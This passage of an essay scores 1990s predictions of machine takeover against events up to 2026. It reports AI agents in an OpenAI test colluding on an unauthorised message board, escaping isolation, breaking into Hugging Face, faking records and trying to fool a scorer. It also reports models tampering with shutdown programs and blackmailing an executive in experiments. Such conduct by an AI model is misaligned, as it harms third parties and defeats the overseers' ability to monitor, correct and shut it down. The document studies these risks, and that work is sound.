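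Standing explains more of the difference, at least if it means more than a title. Although Warwick was a professor, critics could say that he gained from every alarming headline. Joy had spent his career building computers and seemed to have little to gain from frightening people about them. That made people more willing to listen to Joy, but it isn't evidence that he reasoned better about robots than Warwick did.

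None of the four warnings gave ordinary readers much to do. Readers convinced by Tebbutt could only worry, and those convinced by Joy could only hope that scientists would stop. Collins's switch was the most concrete proposal, but it required governments to agree on who should control it. People probably failed to act more because they had no obvious next step than because they disbelieved the warnings.

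The historian Jill Lepore offers a more political explanation in an essay from her 2026 book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, published in The Guardian. Marcellus' *Democracy v the machine* summarises the essay. Lepore argues that many people foresaw the harm computers would do to democracy, but democracies failed to listen. Her examples include Langdon Winner and Joseph Weizenbaum, who built an early chatbot and later called it "obscene" to give computers functions that require human respect and understanding. She blames Silicon Valley's belief in radical self-interest and the politicians who left its companies almost unregulated. In 1995 the Republican leader Newt Gingrich closed the Office of Technology Assessment, the only federal body responsible for considering the consequences of new technology.

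Lepore's warnings are mostly about companies and governments using machines to rule people. In an interview with NPR host Michel Martin, carried in Texas Public Radio's *Author Jill Lepore discusses new book* (2026), she called the result "government by machine instead of government by consent". That is quite different from a network that defends itself, so the neglect of the warnings she describes doesn't show that Collins or Warwick deserved more attention. Her explanation also fits them imperfectly, because they wrote in Britain, where Parliament had its own small office for science and technology throughout the 1990s, and their warnings still had no effect.

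She is more persuasive about the press. She told Martin that most of the change happened by accident, but that by the 2010s journalists were giving Silicon Valley's entrepreneurs "cultish worship". She also complains, according to Joanna Kavenna in Literary Review, that technology companies have read dystopian novels as "a set of assembly instructions". If they have, a novel like *Computer One* could fail as a warning even with readers who took it seriously.

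According to Scientific American, Lepore is interested in how the robots got so much power and who gave it to them, a part of the story that storytellers usually skip. Warwick spent little time on this because he expected greater intelligence to bring power with it. Tebbutt had answered the question in 1983, in the column that drew no known reply, by saying that people would hand decisions over to computers because the computers' advice was usually good.

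## Which of the predictions came true?

How people received a warning doesn't show whether it was right, but enough time has passed to check some of the predictions against events up to early October 2026.

The table below leaves out Tebbutt and Epstein because nobody can fairly score a prediction that has no deadline or that no event could contradict. The sceptics set no deadline either, but they meant their claims to hold generally, so it is reasonable to ask how well the claims have lasted.

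The Independent's *Computer dilemma as scientist warns of `unfriendly' machines* reported two of the forecasts in December 1996, just after Intel had demonstrated a computer that did a trillion calculations a second. Kevin Warwick told the newspaper that in ten years there would be machines "as complex as a brain". Peter Cochrane, head of research at the telephone company BT, expected intelligent computers within 15 to 20 years that were "alive", in that they would be born, die and propagate.

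| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | By October 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence will arrive between 2005 and 2030 | 2030 | Programs surpass people at many skills, but not at all of them | Not yet due |
| Warwick to Connor, 1995 | A computer will match some human thinking abilities | 2045 | Programs write software and hold conversations | Met |
| Warwick to Connor, 1995 | Machines could begin to take over | 2100 | They have not | Not yet due |
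| Warwick in The Independent, 1996 | Machines will be as complex as a brain | 2006 | The answer depends on the meaning of "complex" | Too vague |
| Cochrane in The Independent, 1996 | Intelligent computers will be "alive" | 2011 to 2016 | Programs could copy themselves long before he spoke | Too vague |
| Publisher of *March of the Machines*, 1997 | Robots could be as intelligent as humans | 2007 | None came close by 2007 | Missed |
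| Collins in Prospect, later 1990s | Computers will control factories that make computers | Late 2030s | Factories are highly automated, but people still run and supply them | Not yet due |
| Collins in Prospect, later 1990s | People have at most two or three decades of reasonable safety | About 2017 to 2029 | There has been no catastrophe, but some serious incidents | Too vague |
| Warwick to Salon, 1999 | Computer brains will have roughly human power | 2019 to 2029 | Computers are fast enough on some estimates of the brain | Not yet due |
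| Partridge, 1994 | Collins's fears are groundless | None | There has been no takeover, but linked programs have attacked a company | Partly met |
| Cahn in The Spectator, 1994 | Computers cannot make circuits | None | Machines do most of the steps, and people keep the machines going | Partly met |
| Cahn in The Spectator, 1994 | People who can press a switch are quite safe | None | People stopped the attackers, but late | Partly met |
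| Kling, 1999 | There is very little demand for a general-purpose superhuman mind | None | Several large companies are trying to build one | Missed |

Warwick's 1995 forecast is the only one of his that clearly came true. It was a safe prediction, because chess programs had arguably already matched some human thinking abilities.

Whether Warwick was right in 1996 depends on what he meant by "complex". A human brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections between its cells. Blue Gene/L, an IBM machine that was the fastest computer of 2006, had about 32 terabytes of memory, or around 280 trillion one-bit memory cells. Warwick was right if complexity is the number of parts, but badly wrong if it is an organisation that can do what a brain does. He probably meant something closer to the second, since he added that after ten years it was "anybody's guess what will happen". Cochrane's forecast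 has a similar weakness. The Morris worm had births, deaths and propagation in 1988, so whether the forecast came true depends on how intelligent a program must be to count.

Warwick's 1999 estimate has until 2029 and combines two claims, one of them about raw speed. That claim can be checked against estimates from the 1992 workshop that Vinge described. The fastest computers then did about 60 billion calculations a second. Participants estimated that the brain did between a thousand and ten billion times as many, or 60 trillion to 600 million trillion. The fastest computer on the public list in 2025 did about 1.8 million trillion, which is some 30,000 times the low estimate and a three-hundredth of the high one. Nobody knows, therefore, whether computers passed the brain's raw speed long ago or are still far short of it.

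Ability is easier to observe. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the American company OpenAI, to go through a huge quantity of records. They finished in days with its help, but thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors. Because the model was far faster than a person but had worse judgement, it is hard to place on a single scale of "power".

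### Factories and safety

The deadline for Collins's forecast about factories is still about a decade away. Chip plants already use computers to schedule the work and carry silicon wafers from one machine to the next. Fanuc, a Japanese company, has had robots building other robots since about 2001, sometimes for weeks with nobody present. If this counts as controlling a factory, Collins was right early. But he predicted that machines would also supply whatever the factories need. People still mine the metals, build the plants and repair the equipment.

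Collins's "two or three decades" of reasonable safety end between about 2017 and 2029. He said an era of increasing risk would follow, which is very difficult to check because a risk can be real for years without anything happening. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 per cent a year, ten years would pass without one about 90 per cent of the time. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence against his prediction, and growing alarm among experts is weak evidence for it. Still, his timing looks better now than it would have in 2017.

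### The sceptics' record

Partridge was right that no network of 1994 was about to turn on people. He supported this with the field's history of failed predictions, which was a fair guide for a few years. But that history showed only that the methods tried so far had not worked, and researchers later found better ones. By late 2026 "groundless" was too strong, because linked programs had broken into a company's computers when nobody wanted them to. The network Collins feared most, one that attacks people to protect itself, still hadn't appeared.

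Cahn wrote that a computer could not copy a circuit mask, the stencil for a chip's wiring. This was literally wrong even in 1994, when computers already controlled the electron beams that drew the masks. But it has held up well as a claim about the whole industry, for the same reasons that Collins's loop has not yet closed.

Kling was the least accurate. In 1999 he had good reason to think that companies wanted robotic arms rather than superhuman minds, but demand can change once a product works. Gray describes in *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it* how Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind to build artificial general intelligence, a system that can handle almost any kind of intellectual work. OpenAI has the same aim.

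The remaining prediction is Cahn's claim that people are quite safe as long as they can press a switch. An event in July 2026 came close to testing it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps. It meant to keep them apart from one another and off the open internet, but some found a way to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for other people.

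OpenAI allowed three outsiders to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had used a message board nobody had authorised. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, an average of about ten a minute. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

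The agents were trying to pass a test. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs are impossible to break into in the way the instructions require, and agents with an impossible task looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them, so they looked for a way to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

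The agents had begun leaving messages two months earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, an agent in training that needed a missing file left a note in a shared store of software: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. By July the agents had reply addresses, shared tools and a rough division of labour. One agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop one another from interfering with shared work, with mixed success. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about forty seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came.

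Most of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity until 19 July and began to contain it the next day.

OpenAI had earlier chances to act. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff who responded found that agents in an earlier round of the same test were using an improvised message board. They advised that the test could continue. OpenAI took the compromised software store offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several such signs.

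The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable because they come from stored records, but the account of the agents' motives is less so. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them enormous, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were running on the same model. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they could not rule it out.

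### What the early writers foresaw

Wiener came closest when he warned in 1960 that people might not know they should turn a machine off until it was too late. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time that week, but its incident responders had not understood what the message board meant. Cahn's switch worked, but OpenAI pressed it a week after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended. Pressing it was still worthwhile because agents had kept attacking OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

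Wiener's other worry, about putting the wrong purpose into a machine, applies too. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' skill, but the agents were working towards a passing score, even on tasks with no honest solution.

Collins was right that the behaviour of a network can be hard to predict from its parts. Wijk and colleagues thought the agents together reached several results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, however long it ran. One agent found the login details that opened the way into Hugging Face and discovered the first serious weakness there. It might have got that far without the board, but hundreds of others would not have followed within hours.

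The agents did not need to merge into the single organism Collins described to do this. In the example of the shop, the warehouse and the delivery firm, the owners had to supply a common format, a common goal and a rule about who acts. Nearly all the agents at OpenAI shared a format and a goal from the start, because about 95 per cent of those in the attack were copies of one experimental model and all of them were taking the same test. They made up their own rules about who acts. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, which may partly explain this.

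Brown and Duguid had been reassured by machines' inability to reach an agreement. But the agents reached agreements within days, although they often broke them.

Kevin Warwick predicted that machines would create their own languages. The agents wrote in terse English full of abbreviations and code names, and after one of them accidentally impersonated another, they started signing messages to prove who had sent them. The investigators could interpret the messages, though this was hard without a lot of context. The larger problem was that there were too many messages for people to read.

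### What they did not foresee

Collins and Warwick both expected machines to defend themselves, but in this case some agents risked failing their own tasks, and sometimes crashed or ended their own runs, to get information that would help the others cheat. Other agents acted as recruiters and pressured those with little computing budget left. Omohundro's reasoning explains this better than Collins's does. An agent with one task to finish has no use for survival afterwards, and if it has already given up on the task, it loses nothing by stopping.

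The agents also resisted little when people shut them out. When Hugging Face cancelled their access, one decided to wait in case the fault was temporary, and another posted a notice that a login no longer worked. They were willing to deceive, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done, mostly small tests. But where the investigators could read the reasoning behind the tampering, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people.

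Collins expected Asimov's first law to fail because experience would wear it away. The law did fail, but the agents could still state it. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the other agents.

People were also much more involved than in most of the warnings. They started the agents, set the tasks (some of them impossible by accident), supplied the computers, and turned off some of the usual safeguards so the test would measure the models' full ability. Epstein imagined a program that multiplies by itself through the Net, but here a company deliberately launched tens of thousands of agents. None of the early writers pictured machines escaping during a company's test of how dangerous they were.

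### A forum for machines

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, less than six months before the break-in, had seemed to fulfil the predictions much more openly. Within days, it had posts about machine consciousness, the end of humanity, secret languages and a religion called Crustafarianism. In the New Statesman that April, Gray reported that the agents had discussed how to evade human monitoring and considered forming a trade union. He mentioned a suggestion that people had hacked the forum, but still used Moltbook to support his view that AI is passing beyond human control.

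The people behind the forum's posts were easy to overlook. The security company Wiz found that 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each, and that anyone could pose as an agent and post. *Hacking Moltbook* describes how Wiz's staff gained access to the entire database within minutes.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to work out which posts people had prompted. The software that runs most of the agents wakes them at regular intervals, but a person can tell an agent to post at any moment. Li therefore measured how irregularly each account posted, by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores zero. Li took scores below 0.5 as a sign that the agent was running by itself, and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence.

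Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were in the first group, 54.8 per cent were in the second, and the rest were in between. None of the six topics that made Moltbook famous began with a clearly regular account.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. Suppose an agent posts every two hours, but its owner closes the laptop at night. Each day then has five gaps of two hours and one of 14. The average gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 4.5, which gives a score of 1.1. Li's method would class the agent as human-influenced, although its owner only closed the laptop.

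Li mainly checked the method against a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. But Li writes in one place that the irregular accounts came back first and in another that the regular ones did, so the check provides little evidence for or against the method.

Regular timing doesn't show that an agent chose what to write, either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and topics. An agent can follow such a file for months without further instructions from its owner. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) concludes that outsiders cannot tell whether a given account belongs to an independent agent, an agent directed by a person, or a person, because the site does not check. The exact share of activity that people directed is therefore unknown, but it was clearly large.

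Moltbook's staff also had a great deal of influence. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains that each agent fetched a list of instructions from the site every half-hour and carried it out. When the staff changed the list in early March, the number of daily posts halved. Advice such as "upvote good posts" had no effect until it became a step in the list.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also studied 1.3 million posts to see whether the agents conversed with each other. More than 91 per cent of those who posted never returned to their own threads, and only 3.3 per cent of interactions were mutual, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on sites for people. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found that activity and popularity on Moltbook still follow many of the same statistical patterns as in human communities. This doesn't show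 who was in control, because a crowd can follow such patterns whether or not somebody prompted its members.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought Moltbook on 10 March, according to *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), which found no visible change in activity around that date. By the autumn the excitement had faded. *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis by the Brazilian magazine Exame, found that ten accounts had written 52 per cent of the posts in its sample from June to September. The share of sampled posts that mentioned Crustafarianism had fallen from 16.7 per cent to 0.7 per cent, and more posts were about software engineering.

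On Moltbook, people invited agents to talk to one another but gave them little else to do. At OpenAI, people tried to stop agents from talking, but the agents had a difficult task and could help one another with it. The agents on Moltbook exchanged far more messages, but their exchanges led to far less. Tebbutt and Collins paid most attention to how closely machines were connected, but a shared task seems to have mattered more.

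### Research on agents that interact

Researchers had described much of this danger before July 2026. In February 2025 Hammond and colleagues published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a long report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on how AI systems can work together. They divided the ways in which groups of agents can go wrong into three:

- **Miscoordination:** the agents have the same goal but fail to act together, like the three computers that ordered too much bread.
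- **Conflict:** the agents have different goals, like Warwick's two defence systems.
- **Collusion:** the agents co-operate when people don't want them to, as on the message board at OpenAI.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one failure can make another worse. Better communication would have prevented the surplus of bread, but OpenAI's agents needed it to cheat. Hammond and colleagues also listed seven conditions that make such failures more likely, including network effects and "emergent agency", in which a group comes to have goals or abilities that its members lack. Emergent agency is a more careful version of Collins's idea. Much of their evidence came from small experiments and from comparisons with markets and other human institutions, so they could show what might go wrong but not how often it would.

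### Models that resist being switched off

Other researchers have tested whether a model will interfere with its own shutdown. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) of Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous abilities in AI, reported the best-known tests in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. They gave models a series of simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. The model could allow the shutdown or alter the shutdown program and carry on.

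Several leading models sometimes altered the mechanism meant to shut them down. Some did so even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown, and the highest rate, for one combination of model and instructions, was 97 per cent of runs. The results varied greatly with the model and the wording of the instructions, and many models hardly ever resisted.

One objection is that the models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and had to guess which mattered more. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, tested this in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* When they clearly told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in the models they tried. This is strong evidence that those models had no independent wish to survive. Clear instructions are less reassuring as a safety measure, because models don't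 always follow them. OpenAI clearly told the agents in its test to use only one particular weakness in each target, but they went to great lengths to get round that rule.

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, tested 16 models by putting each in charge of email at an invented company. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

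The researchers designed the story so that blackmail was almost the only way out, so these figures can't be used to estimate what models do in ordinary offices. The models may also have suspected a test. In a version where Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the situation was real, it resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. So a model that behaves well in a test it recognises may behave worse elsewhere.

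The maths problems and the break-in at Hugging Face both suggest that the programs treated staying on as a means to an end. In Palisade's tests, some models kept themselves running when a shutdown would have left a task unfinished. At OpenAI, some agents ended their own runs when that would help the others with theirs. A machine that simply disliked being switched off, as Warwick imagined, would not have ended its own run. Whether these programs resist being switched off therefore depends heavily on the task people have given them.
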